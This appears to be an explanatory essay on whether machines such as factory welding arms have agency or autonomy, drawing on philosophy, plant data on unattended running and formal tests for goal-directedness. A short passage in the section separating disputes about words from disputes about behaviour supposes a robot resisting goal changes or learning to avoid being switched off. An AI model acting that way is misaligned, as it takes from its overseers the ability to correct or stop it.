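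Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, explain that on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account, a person is fully autonomous only if she wants to have the desire she acts on. A smoker who wishes she did not want a cigarette but smokes anyway acts intentionally, so she is an agent, but she is not fully autonomous. A welding arm has no desires to endorse or reject, so it cannot meet Frankfurt's condition. Critics answer that endorsing a desire is not enough for autonomy, because an oppressive upbringing may have shaped the values by which a person judges her desires.

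Formosa and colleagues place autonomy on a spectrum. At the bottom is machine autonomy, the ability to follow a complex algorithm in response to the environment without real-time human input, as a self-driving car does but a remote-controlled car does not. At the top is full autonomy, which requires setting one's own goals, having a real choice among worthwhile options, and being able to reflect on and change one's values. They illustrate the lack of real choice with Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later.

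In this scheme, agency without full autonomy is common. A bacterium is a basic agent because it adapts to its surroundings in order to survive, but it lacks full autonomy because it does not examine its values. Chan and colleagues' factory robot has autonomy without agency only because they use "autonomy" for something near the bottom of the spectrum. Formosa and colleagues could accept that a welding arm runs all night without an operator and still deny that it has either basic agency or full autonomy.

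They also deny that current AI systems have either property. Their two main reasons are that the systems' objectives come from people and that the systems cannot adapt to new contexts. The second reason is more plausible for the chatbots they discuss than for AI agents that try another method when the first one fails. In the opinion piece *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) also considers AI a tool, because an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates itself and reflects on itself. An AI system that makes and revises plans has at least something like forethought, so the case against its agency depends more on intention and reflection.

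### Whether designers remain in control

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, worry that the word "autonomous" makes machines sound as if they were beyond human control. They define an artefact as autonomous if its course of action takes shape while it runs, in response to its environment and without human intervention. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers runs without help but is not autonomous, because its programmer has already fixed every step. A garden-watering device with a humidity sensor is more autonomous than one on a timer, which the owner has to switch off after heavy rain. The camera-guided arm resembles the device with the sensor. The blind arm resembles the prime-number program, so by this definition it is not autonomous even if it runs for a week.

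Johnson and Verdicchio describe AI research as designing artefacts that can achieve a goal without a programmer fully specifying their course of action. This is close to what Chan and colleagues call underspecification. But Johnson and Verdicchio also claim, in a sentence that Chan and colleagues quote, that designers control what such artefacts do.

Johnson and Verdicchio attribute unpredictability to missing information. The output of an ordinary random-number generator looks random only to people who do not know its function and the exact moment it started. They also discuss robot arms that Google trained to open doors. The engineers wrote commands that roughly guided the arms. The computers added small random changes at every attempt and recorded the movements that worked best.

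The engineers controlled the door-opening arms in the sense that they wrote the initial commands and set up the process by which the arms improved, but they did not choose the movements the arms eventually used. Chan and colleagues mean control over such choices when they say that machine-learning systems are not fully under human control. Unpredictability alone is poor evidence of agency, since a random-number generator is unpredictable too. The arms are a better candidate for agency because the movements that nobody specified open the door.

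Johnson and Verdicchio also fear that talk of autonomous machines hides the people who design and deploy them. Chan and colleagues share this concern but reply that people can be responsible for a system they do not fully control. An employer, for example, may be liable for negligently hiring somebody who causes harm. Chan and colleagues also want to hold companies and regulators to account and examine the economic incentives behind developers' decisions. They warn that people who think AI agency is impossible will not recognise when they are giving up their own agency to machines.

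The comparison with employers shows that responsibility need not pass to the machine. It helps less in deciding how much blame a developer deserves, because negligence usually depends on what a careful person could have foreseen. A developer might take every reasonable precaution and still fail to foresee the method a learned system uses.

### Disputes about words and disputes about behaviour

A dispute about agency is only about words if both sides expect the same behavior from the machine. If somebody moves the fixture, for example, everyone expects the blind arm to weld in the old place, whether or not they call it an agent. Kantians and roboticists agree that the arm can run all night and will never refuse on principle to weld, so their disagreement about whether it is autonomous is also about words.

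Unlike the blind arm, the camera-guided one can follow a part that has moved. Underspecification also makes a practical difference, because if the welding gun breaks, a scripted arm stops or fails, but a system that chooses its own means might use glue.

Norms that come from the machine itself should also affect behaviour, at least in principle. If the plant reduced the target from 22 spots to 18, a robot with no norms of its own would work to the new number. A robot whose norms came from its own survival should resist changes that threatened its survival, even if nobody had rewarded it for doing so. Such resistance could be ambiguous evidence, though. A robot trained to finish as many cars as possible might also learn to avoid being switched off, because it finishes no cars while it is off.

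Whether intentions affect behaviour depends on what they are. If they require conscious experience, two machines could behave identically although only one had intentions. If they are beliefs and aims that respond to new information, a machine without them should behave differently from an agent that has them. A human welder who hears that the company has cancelled a car model will probably stop or ask what to do, even without a rule for cancellations. A welding arm will continue until somebody changes its instructions. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* notes that people adjust to the agents around them. For example, somebody whose cat likes to push things off tables stops leaving mugs there.

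The disagreement about designers' control is the easiest to test. Before a run, the designers could write down how they expect the machine to reach its goal. They could provide the program for the blind arm, but for the door-opening arms they could give only the goal and the initial commands, not the exact movement that would eventually open the door.

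## How long factory robots run alone, and what people still do

Whether factory robots have operational autonomy depends on how long they run alone. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published by the International Federation of Robotics in September 2026, reports that factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots that year, 354,000 of them in China. The federation does not count the hours that robots run alone. Evidence about those hours comes from individual plants, usually from a company that sells robots or has bought some.

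### The thirty-day factory

The best-known unattended factory belongs to FANUC, a Japanese manufacturer of robots and machine-tool controllers that uses its own robots to build more of them. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) repeats the usual figures, that the factory builds 50 robots in 24 hours and can run untended for up to 30 days, but attributes them only to "one estimate". Kusuda (2008), in *Direct input and output system*, describes a FANUC system for 720 hours of unattended manufacturing. Since 720 hours is exactly 30 days, the 30-day and 720-hour figures may well have the same origin.

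Tetsuro Mori of Seibu Electric created the system that moved materials through FANUC's plants. Kusuda interviewed him and argues that earlier reports had praised the robots and overlooked this system. Mori had an obvious interest in this view, but the arithmetic supports it. A robot that handles one part a minute gets through 43,200 parts in 720 hours. For nobody to enter the building in that time, something has to store that many blanks, bring them to the robot and take the finished parts away.

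FANUC's own descriptions are more modest. According to its *Introduction of Factories*, the robot cells that machine parts can run unmanned for "long hours, including nights and weekends". FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes a building where machines do everything from supplying the material to shipping. Assembly needs more people. Workers put together spindles and heavy parts with help from collaborative robots, which are arms designed to share a space with people. FANUC's newsletter *NEWS 2023-Ⅲ* (2023) describes automatic assembly cells in the factory that builds robots, but also hand assembly in which collaborative robots now help tighten the bolts.

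According to the newsletter, by 2023 FANUC could build more than 15,000 robots a month at its two sites, or about 500 a day. The popular estimate of 50 a day must therefore be old or cover only part of the production, and its figure of 30 days may be just as out of date.

Design World, a trade magazine, quotes Gary Zywiol, a vice president of FANUC's American robotics company, as saying that FANUC turns off the lights, air conditioning and heat. This may have been true of some buildings, but FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant, opened in 2018, where the company controls temperature and humidity, partly to protect workers from heatstroke.

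Anderson (2014), in *More Robots = More Jobs*, gives an eyewitness account of a busload of visitors walking past rows of untended machines in one of FANUC's buildings. When they noticed a single worker, with what looked like cleaning or lubricating equipment, they turned to stare at him. The account covers only one building on an open day, but the machines there had no operator in the narrow sense of someone running them, even though someone was maintaining them.

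At Tsukuba, machines also do nearly all the loading. Robots pick raw workpieces out of a jumbled pile with a magnet or a vacuum gripper, and driverless carts carry parts from one process to the next. Thirteen cells, each with four to six robots and four to six machine tools, do the machining. FANUC still lists visual inspection and screw inspection as hard to automate.

China's best-known example is Xiaomi's phone factory in the Changping district of Beijing, which the electronics company's founder, Lei Jun, presented in July 2024. Xiaomi says the factory runs around the clock and can make 10 million phones a year, or about one every three seconds. Neither figure measures how long the factory runs unattended, since a plant with three shifts of technicians also runs around the clock.

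### Nights, weekends and alarms

Elsewhere, most claims range from a single shift to a few days. SEISANZAI Japan's *Next-generation smart factory with 30% increase in MC production capacity* (2019) reports up to 72 hours of unattended running at DS3, a Japanese machine-tool plant that has automated even the collection of metal chips and cutting oil. *Lights out EDM machine*, a trade report from 2002, gives a longer figure of up to a fortnight, but as a goal rather than a recorded result. Portway Tool and Gauge in Stourbridge, England, had bought a new cell to achieve it, in which an industrial robot serves two machines that cut tooling components with electric sparks.

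Fabco-Air, a Florida company that makes pneumatic valves and actuators, is probably closer to ordinary practice. Its operations director, Kevin Cradduck, told Machine Design that staff set up and test the lathes during the day shift, then leave them running all night and all weekend. Magazines feed the lathes metal bar. Robots have begun to collect the finished parts and hold them up to a camera to be measured. If a tool breaks, the system can stop the lathe, or keep it running and set the bad parts aside.

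About 15 years earlier, each machine had an automatic dialler. When a machine stopped at night, the dialler phoned an employee, who came in to restart it. Operators now watch a dashboard on their phones and decide whether to go in when a machine stops. Cradduck would not go in for a machine that had only two hours of work left.

Fabco-Air's employees monitor the lathes from home at night, so they are still operators by ISO's definition. In the narrower sense of the word, the lathes have no operator until an employee decides to act.

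Often a single manual step limits how long a machine can run. At Athena 3D, a 3D printing company in Arizona, up to 16 printers used to sit idle overnight because someone had to change the print bed before the next job could start. A robot arm now does this simple task, which was the last one that required a person to be there. The company says it now makes twice as many parts.

At some plants, nobody responds when a machine's alarm goes off. *Working Without Workers*, a news article about American factories, quotes a Mr Pierson, who would rather find a broken machine in the morning and work out the root cause. In his experience, people who tend machines find ways to keep them going without fixing the underlying problem. At Evans Findings, another company in the article, the machines ran without workers during the second shift, from 3 p.m. to 10:30 p.m.

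Most of these plants cut or shape material. Assembly plants that run without people are much rarer. De Boer, an industry source quoted in the trade magazine Assembly, says there is no business case for using them to make products such as cars, appliances and furniture, because eliminating the last 30 per cent of human operators is inherently expensive. The magazine also cites a study by the consultancy A.T. Kearney and Drishti Technologies, which found that people still performed 72 per cent of manufacturing tasks.

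### Measuring time without help

Phrases such as "nights and weekends" are hard to compare. Engineers could use more exact measures:

- Mean time between failures is the running time divided by the number of faults.
- Mean time between human interventions is the running time divided by the number of times somebody had to step in.
- The share of cycles completed without help is the fraction of work cycles in which nobody stepped in.

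Suppose a robot cell takes 60 seconds per cycle and stops for help once in every 2,000 cycles:

2,000 × 60 seconds = 120,000 seconds ≈ 33 hours

The cell therefore runs for about 33 hours between interventions and completes 99.95 per cent of its cycles without help. If a stop is equally likely in every cycle, whatever happened before, the chance of completing n cycles in a row without one is:

(1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ

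| Period | Cycles | Chance of no stop |
|---|---|---|
| One 8-hour shift | 480 | 79% |
| A 62-hour weekend | 3,720 | 16% |
| 720 hours | 43,200 | About 4 in 10 billion |

A cell that sounds almost perfect would thus almost certainly stop within 30 days. To have an even chance of running that long, it would need to be about 31 times as reliable, stopping no more than once in about 62,000 cycles.

How long a robot can run unattended depends as much on cycle time as on reliability. A robot that stops once in 2,000 cycles runs for about 333 hours between interventions if each cycle takes ten minutes, but for less than three hours if each takes five seconds. This is probably one reason the longest unattended periods come from machining. A machine tool spends many minutes cutting one part, so the robot that loads it does little and has few chances to fail.

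A robot cell can recover from some faults without a person. When a camera at Tsukuba fails to find a part, the cell repeats the step without stopping. If nine out of ten faults in the 60-second cell were of this kind and a second attempt fixed them, the mean time between failures would still be 33 hours, but the mean time between interventions would rise to 333 hours. Linking machines shortens that time. If five of the original cells form a line and a stop in one halts them all, someone has to intervene every 6.7 hours on average.

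The time between interventions is the most relevant of these measures for operational autonomy, but it is easy to inflate. A company might leave out a restart by phone, or a worker refilling the bar magazine on Saturday morning. A plant that leaves broken machines until the next day has no interventions all night, even if the machines stopped at midnight. The figure means little unless the company also reports how much the machines produced.

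### When the preparation fails

Many stops begin with a part that arrives late or gets stuck. Yamafuji (2009), in *Unmanned Production Using Intelligent Robots*, investigated seven plants at seven companies and found that minor stoppages caused by parts feeding were among the most serious and frequent troubles on automatic assembly lines. After simulations and experiments on a pilot plant, Yamafuji was confident that intelligent robots could replace the support staff. Where they have not, people still clear the jams, and many of the robot-related deaths in Layne's study happened during this kind of work.

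FANUC ran into similar trouble when it first tried to automate a whole process. Its *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes a factory that has made sheet-metal cabinets for robot controllers since 2000. Robots cut, bent, welded and painted the metal, but the layout made it inefficient to move parts around, and the company wanted fewer minor stoppages. For a second building, in 2011, engineers changed the layout and put stores and buffers between the machines, which reduced waiting. They also gave the robots cameras, which FANUC says significantly improved reliability. When the company renewed the first building in 2022, its goal was to run for long hours "with minimal staff".

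The most famous failure is General Motors' Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985 with about 260 robots. In May 1986 the Wall Street Journal reported that the plant was building cars at only about half the planned rate and that painting robots had sprayed one another. In 1991 the Economist described robots that smashed cars and dismembered each other. There is little doubt that the plant started slowly, but the individual episodes rest on journalists' accounts, and the more colourful 1991 version deserves less weight than the 1986 report because it was written years later.

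All the stories could be true without any of the robots having any freedom. If a software fault starts a painting arm at the wrong moment, the arm may spray another robot. The arms at Hamtramck could have been as capable as those in a plant that ran smoothly, because much of the difference between such plants depends on whether the car and the program arrive at the right time.

### From replayed motion to learned control

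Factory machines vary widely in how much they decide while they run. Kodaira (2024), in *Systematic Survey on Industrial Robots*, a history of the Japanese industry, traces the development from robots that replay set motions to robots that correct their movements and vehicles that find their own way. Machines controlled by models that learn their behaviour from training data decide the most.

| Machine | What people fix beforehand | What the machine settles at run time |
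|---|---|---|
| Arm that replays stored motion | Every position and the order | Almost nothing |
| Arm with camera or force correction | The task, the parts and the rules for correcting | Where the part lies and whether it fits |
| Mobile robot that plans routes | The destination and the planning method | The path around obstacles |
| Arm or humanoid driven by a learned model | The task and the training | The movements, and sometimes the order of the steps |

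Cameras and force sensors let a robot work without some of the fixtures and feeders that hold parts in place. A force sensor in the wrist can detect whether a connector has gone all the way in, and the robot can pull gently to test whether it will stay. But sensing also adds ways to fail. Kodaira explains that a robot picking parts from a bin may lift two that are tangled together, or may have to put a part down and grip it again. Sometimes it finds nothing it can grasp, and one remedy is to shake the bin.

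Kodaira also distinguishes two kinds of robot intelligence with two Japanese words, both pronounced *jiritsu*. One means standing alone, and the other means governing oneself. A factory has a production plan to meet, so it needs a robot that governs itself well enough to stay out of unforeseen situations, not one that acts independently of the plan. This helps explain why manufacturers have mostly let robots make only a few decisions at run time, where those decisions prevent a stop.

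Early driverless carts followed magnetic tape on the floor, while newer ones map their surroundings and plan a route. A machine that chooses its own route may not have the same freedom in the rest of its job. Supply Chain Management Review describes a machine at a Hirotec plant in the United States made up of a self-driving vehicle and a two-armed robot. The vehicle drives itself to a workstation, where the arms dip parts into a row of buckets in a timed sequence. At the time of the article, the parts still had to be delivered to the station, so the machine could work only until they ran out.

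Learned models let a machine make more decisions. In a FANUC demonstration, an industrial arm follows instructions in ordinary language to collect the parts for an order. An AI agent interprets the request, has the robot photograph the order form, reads the text and directs the arm to move the trays and parts. A person no longer has to program each step, but the demonstration is not evidence that the arm could do this all night.

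Kodaira found no humanoid robots at work in industry and saw no use that required an expensive human shape. A small number have since reached factories. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*, a Romanian news report, cites the federation's figure of about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. Buyers wanted many of these to generate training data for AI models rather than to do the work itself. Carmakers testing humanoids typically use fewer than ten.

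In November 2025, Figure, an American manufacturer of humanoids, reported on one such test. It said its robots had spent 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, placing sheet-metal parts on a fixture for welding, the same job that workers did by hand at Rover's Swindon plant. By the company's count, the robots loaded more than 90,000 parts and ran for more than 1,250 hours, which is equivalent to about 52 days of continuous running.

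The company's targets were to place more than 99 per cent of parts successfully and to need no interventions during a shift. These don't show how often people actually intervened. The company's totals imply an average of 72 parts an hour. At that rate, a robot that placed exactly 99 per cent of parts correctly would misplace one about every 83 minutes. Some of those errors might not need a person, if the robot could detect them and try again.

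A robot with more freedom of choice therefore does not necessarily run alone for longer. The longest unattended runs that companies report are by machining cells that repeat a narrow task, while the humanoids at BMW, which had far more to work out, ran in shifts under close observation. The humanoids could still rank higher on Antsaklis's measure, because a system scores higher on it by handling more uncertainty.

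More freedom to decide does not always shorten the time a robot can run alone. The cameras in FANUC's sheet-metal factory gave the robots slightly more to decide and made them more reliable. The retries at Tsukuba also help, because a cell that can try again needs fewer visits. A learned controller that recovered from most of its mistakes might eventually run for longer than a scripted arm in the same job. A manufacturer would have to run the same task with each kind of controller to find out, because the plants described here also differ in their products, cycle times and supplies of parts.

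A manufacturer may keep an operator near a robot controlled by a learned model long after the robot has stopped needing much help. Engineers can watch a stored program run from start to finish before they leave the robot unattended, but they cannot watch every movement that a learned model might make. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, AI-driven autonomy makes testing, validation and human oversight more complex.

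## Tests that tell an agent from a device

A plant's records can show how long a robot ran before somebody had to step in, but not whether it was pursuing a goal. Definitions have not settled the question either, because a blind arm that replays stored positions is an agent under some and not under others. Several researchers have instead looked for a test that an observer could apply to a machine's behaviour. Three of the most detailed tests build on an idea of Daniel Dennett's.

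### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out what it is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores those details and assumes it will work as designed. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, although the prediction fails if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and experience, and what it ought to want, then predicts it will act accordingly.

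Dennett thinks that having beliefs and desires consists in being reliably predictable by someone who attributes them, a method he calls the intentional stance. He raises an obvious objection himself. One can describe a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, and so correctly predict that it will not move. But everybody already knew that it would not move, and chose the belief and desire to fit. The intentional stance is more useful with a chess computer, because someone who knows nothing about its program can rule out most legal moves by assuming that it wants to win.

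The intentional stance adds little for the blind arm, as with the lectern, because anyone who has the arm's stored program can already predict every movement. It is more helpful with a camera-guided arm, because someone who has never seen the program can predict the arm's next movement by assuming that it is trying to reach the part.

Dennett sees "no magic moment" at which a device becomes a real agent. He is willing to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. But the same mechanism, connected differently, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so it has no concept of heat. If engineers gave it a camera, some facts about geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, its internal states would be harder to interpret as being about anything but heating.

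*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes a more cautious claim than Dennett's. It holds that if describing a system as an agent is useful, that is at least good evidence that the system really is one.

### Which explanation fits the behaviour better

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the physical and intentional stances into two competing hypotheses. Under the device hypothesis, the observer describes a system directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs. Under the agent hypothesis, the observer describes it by a goal and assumes that it usually chooses the best action for reaching that goal. The observer gives each hypothesis a prior probability of one half, watches the system and applies Bayes' rule:

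P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the weighted average probability of the observed behaviour across all the agents the observer considers, and D is the same average for devices. In an idealised version, each extra bit needed to describe a device halves its weight, so devices with the shortest descriptions get the most weight.

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge" between the agent and device hypotheses because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo is a clearer case of an agent. It only reacts to the board, but describing its mechanism would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

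They tried the method on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which an experimenter could steer a triangle along any path. The devices were rules for choosing a move from the previous move and whatever was directly in front. The agents each had the goal of reaching one of the balloons, and could make mistakes. The likelihoods they report imply these odds:

| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
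|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon still counts as strong evidence of a goal because that balloon is hard to reach. The random path shows a weakness of the method, since the observer has to choose between two hypotheses that both explain it poorly. The device hypothesis fits slightly better. The result also depends on which agents the observer considers. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent hypothesis lost unless it allowed for changes of goal, in which case it won easily.

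The same method applies to a welding robot. The numbers in this example are invented. One hypothesis is that the robot is a device that replays a stored position. The other is that it is an agent that looks for the part and finds it nine times out of ten. An observer records whether each of five welds hits the part. In the first set of trials, a fixture holds the part in the same place every time. In the second, somebody removes the fixture and puts the part in one of ten places at random.

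| | Part stays put | Part moves among ten places |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the device hits once | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the agent hits once | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the device hits five times | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Chance that the agent hits five times | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Odds after five hits | 1.7 to 1 for the device | 59,000 to 1 for the agent |
| Probability that it is an agent | 0.37 | 0.99998 |

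While the fixture is in place, five hits make the device slightly more likely than the agent, and only because this agent sometimes misses. If the agent never missed, the odds would stay even however many welds the observer watched. The two machines perform almost alike in a structured environment, so an observer can learn very little from ordinary production about which kind is at work.

The odds of 59,000 to 1 also overstate the case for an agent, because they compare it only with a device that replays a position. A device could instead follow the rule "weld wherever the camera detects the part". Suppose this rule also succeeds nine times out of ten, and the observer splits the probability of a device equally between this rule and replaying. The chance of five hits from a device is then about 0.295, and the odds in favour of an agent fall to 2 to 1. This puts the camera-guided arm close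 to even odds, like the thermostat.

### Whether the machine would change its policy

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. An observer might mistake a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe for an agent trying to stop the water, but the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise its profit probably would adapt if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy (the rule that links what a system observes to what it does) if their actions affected the world differently.

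Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

A mouse that chooses left has a 0.30 chance of getting the cheese. If experimenters now put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the chances for left and right swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will choose left.

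Kenton and colleagues make this a formal test by distinguishing ordinary variables, such as where the mouse ends up, from mechanisms, such as how slippery the ice is and what rule the mouse follows. Experimenters change one mechanism while holding the others fixed and check whether the mouse's rule changes. They then repeat the test with the mouse's choice having no effect on anything that follows. If the rule still changes, it was not changing for the sake of the consequences, so the choice does not count as a decision.

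A similar check separates goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under five assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to each change.

If a technician fits the blind arm with a new gun that welds five centimetres to the left of where the old one did, the arm's movements will have different effects. The arm will still repeat the stored positions and put every weld in the wrong place, so the arm alone is not an agent by this test.

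The result changes if the system includes the engineer who reprograms the arm. When she learns about the new gun, she moves every stored position five centimetres to the right. The arm and the engineer together have changed their policy because the new gun changed the effects of their actions. They also pass the check on consequences, since she would have no reason to correct the program if the plant were going to scrap every car body anyway.

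Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room. But designers who knew about the change would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. Similarly, a system trained by reinforcement learning generally does not adapt once its developers have frozen its policy, although the training process does adapt. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

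The camera-guided arm does worse on this test than on the previous one. It adjusts when the part moves, but it follows the rule "weld wherever the camera detects the part", so with the new gun it would miss by five centimetres every time. To pass, it would have to inspect its own welds and revise the rule.

A system that includes people passes the test more easily, because people adapt to so many things. A hammer and a carpenter together would also pass, but that is little evidence that the hammer is an agent. It can also be hard to tell whether a machine has changed its policy. In a comment on zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), a forum post about the paper, Ryan Carey notes that the definition works well when variables divide neatly into ordinary ones and mechanisms. An arm that recalibrates its gun every morning does not fit this division well, because one could say that it changes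 its policy each day or that it has a single policy that includes recalibration.

A failure can also mislead, because an agent can adapt only to changes it can find out about. Experimenters can tell a person that the gun is different, but a learning machine may need many trials to discover it.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition and calls it "functional agency" because it concerns how a system functions, not whether the system has experiences.

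### A score for goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it is pursuing a particular goal than by guessing at random.

The observer first needs a model of what a system with that goal would do. Since such a system might be bad at reaching the goal, MacDermott and colleagues use a separate model for each level of success. Each model is as random as its level of success allows, so that it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. For a single decision, the models have this form:

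probability of action d = exp(β × U(d)) / sum of exp(β × U) over all the actions

U(d) is how well action d is expected to serve the goal. If β is 0, the model chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The observer uses whichever β predicts the system best. The score for a single decision is then:

MEG = average log probability of the actual choices under that model − log(1 / number of options)

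MacDermott and colleagues also use the example of a mouse that can see which side the cheese is on and goes to that side eight times out of ten. The best model predicts its choices with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so its MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistently missing it is just as unlikely to be an accident. No system can score above 0 for a goal it cannot affect.

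The two welding arms can also be scored, again with invented numbers. Each chooses among ten places, and the goal is to hit the part. The camera-guided arm succeeds nine times out of ten, and its misses are spread evenly over the other nine places. With natural logarithms, its score is:

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln(0.1/9) − ln(1/10) ≈ 1.76

| | Part stays put | Part moves among ten places |
|---|---|---|
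| Blind arm | 2.30 | 0 |
| Camera-guided arm | 1.76 | 1.76 |

While the part stays in place, the blind arm gets the maximum score possible with ten options and beats the camera-guided one. When the part moves, the blind arm's score drops to zero, although the arm has not changed. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the observer has sampled, so the score can change when the situations do, a limitation MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge.

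The researchers tested the measure on a small grid where a system had to reach a target without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. As they made its moves more random, its score fell towards zero. In a second experiment, they enlarged the target from one square to up to four. The score for reaching the target fell even though the system still behaved optimally, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. But when they used a program to search for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high. The system always headed for the nearest target squares, so it appeared to have the narrower goal of reaching those.

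The score depends heavily on which goal the observer tests. If the observer asks whether the blind arm is trying to bring its gun to the stored position, the arm scores 2.30 whether or not the part moves. MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic system can get the maximum score for a goal defined by its own actions, so they advise against scoring a language model on the text it produces. They treat MEG as a measure of evidence for goals, so a low score does not show that a system has none. The observer may have overlooked the real goal.

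### Whether the answer depends on the frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices like these. They start from the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set for agency, which they divide into four, and argue that an observer has to make an arbitrary choice to apply each one:

- The observer has to decide where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
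- Whether the system is the source of its own actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. Kenton and colleagues concede that their own test has this limitation.
- The observer has to decide which goals are meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have exactly that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
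- The observer has to decide what counts as adapting. A machine that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of policy does.

The first choice explains why the blind arm fails Kenton and colleagues' test on its own but passes with its engineer. The fourth explains why the camera-guided arm does better when an observer looks at its movements rather than its policy. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, and leave a formal definition of a reference frame and a proof for later work. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and finds problems both with looking at a system's behaviour and with looking at its internal mechanisms.

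Dennett gives the best reply. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well the stance then predicts is "perfectly objective". He imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares. To make these predictions, they do not need to notice that many other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. But if they did not notice this, they would miss a real pattern.

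The answer depends on the choice of frame, but it is still a matter of fact rather than taste. A passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, and both descriptions are true. Likewise, observers who consider the blind arm alone, with a part that moves at random among ten places, will all find that it hits about one time in ten. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. This would exclude the rock's supposed goal, because assuming it doesn't help people predict anything they didn't already know.

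Prediction will not always single out one frame, since the two descriptions of a thermostat predict its behavior about equally well. Dennett accepts that rival interpretations can be equally good, in which case there may be no fact about which is right. Often, though, the reason for asking settles the boundary. A manager who wants to know whether the arm can cope with loose parts overnight should test it without the engineer, who will be at home, but should include her when testing whether the plant can switch to a new car model.

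*Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* accepts the intentional stance but points out that observers largely agree about which things to treat as agents. If agency is subjective, that agreement needs an explanation. Agents may really have something in common, or people may share the same habits of thought. Because the second explanation is possible, the agreement alone does not refute Abel and colleagues.

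### Open-ended pursuit or one narrow correction

None of the three tests shows whether a system can pursue a goal by means that nobody specified. Orseau and colleagues' method would count AlphaGo's network as an agent because a goal explains its moves concisely, but the network can only choose moves in Go. A system can pass Kenton and colleagues' test by adapting to a single kind of change, so a machine that can only correct the aim of its gun may count as an agent, as a person does.

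MEG has a different problem, because its maximum depends on the number of options and not on how different they are. A camera-guided arm that chooses among 10,000 weld positions can score up to ln 10,000, or about 9.2. A machine that chooses between welding a joint and gluing it can score no more than ln 2, or about 0.69, even though it chooses between methods and the arm only chooses where to weld.

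An observer could learn more by trying several kinds of change. The table shows whether each system would still join the parts after each change. One of the arms inspects its welds and corrects its aim.

| Change | Blind arm | Camera-guided arm | Camera-guided arm that inspects its welds | Blind arm and its engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The part shifts by five centimetres | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, once she knows |
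| The gun welds five centimetres to the left | No | No | Yes | Yes, once she knows |
| The gun breaks, but glue is available | No | No | No | Probably |

The arm that inspects its welds copes with more changes than the ordinary camera-guided arm, but it still only corrects positions. No number of these corrections would be evidence that it would find another way to join the parts, such as using glue.

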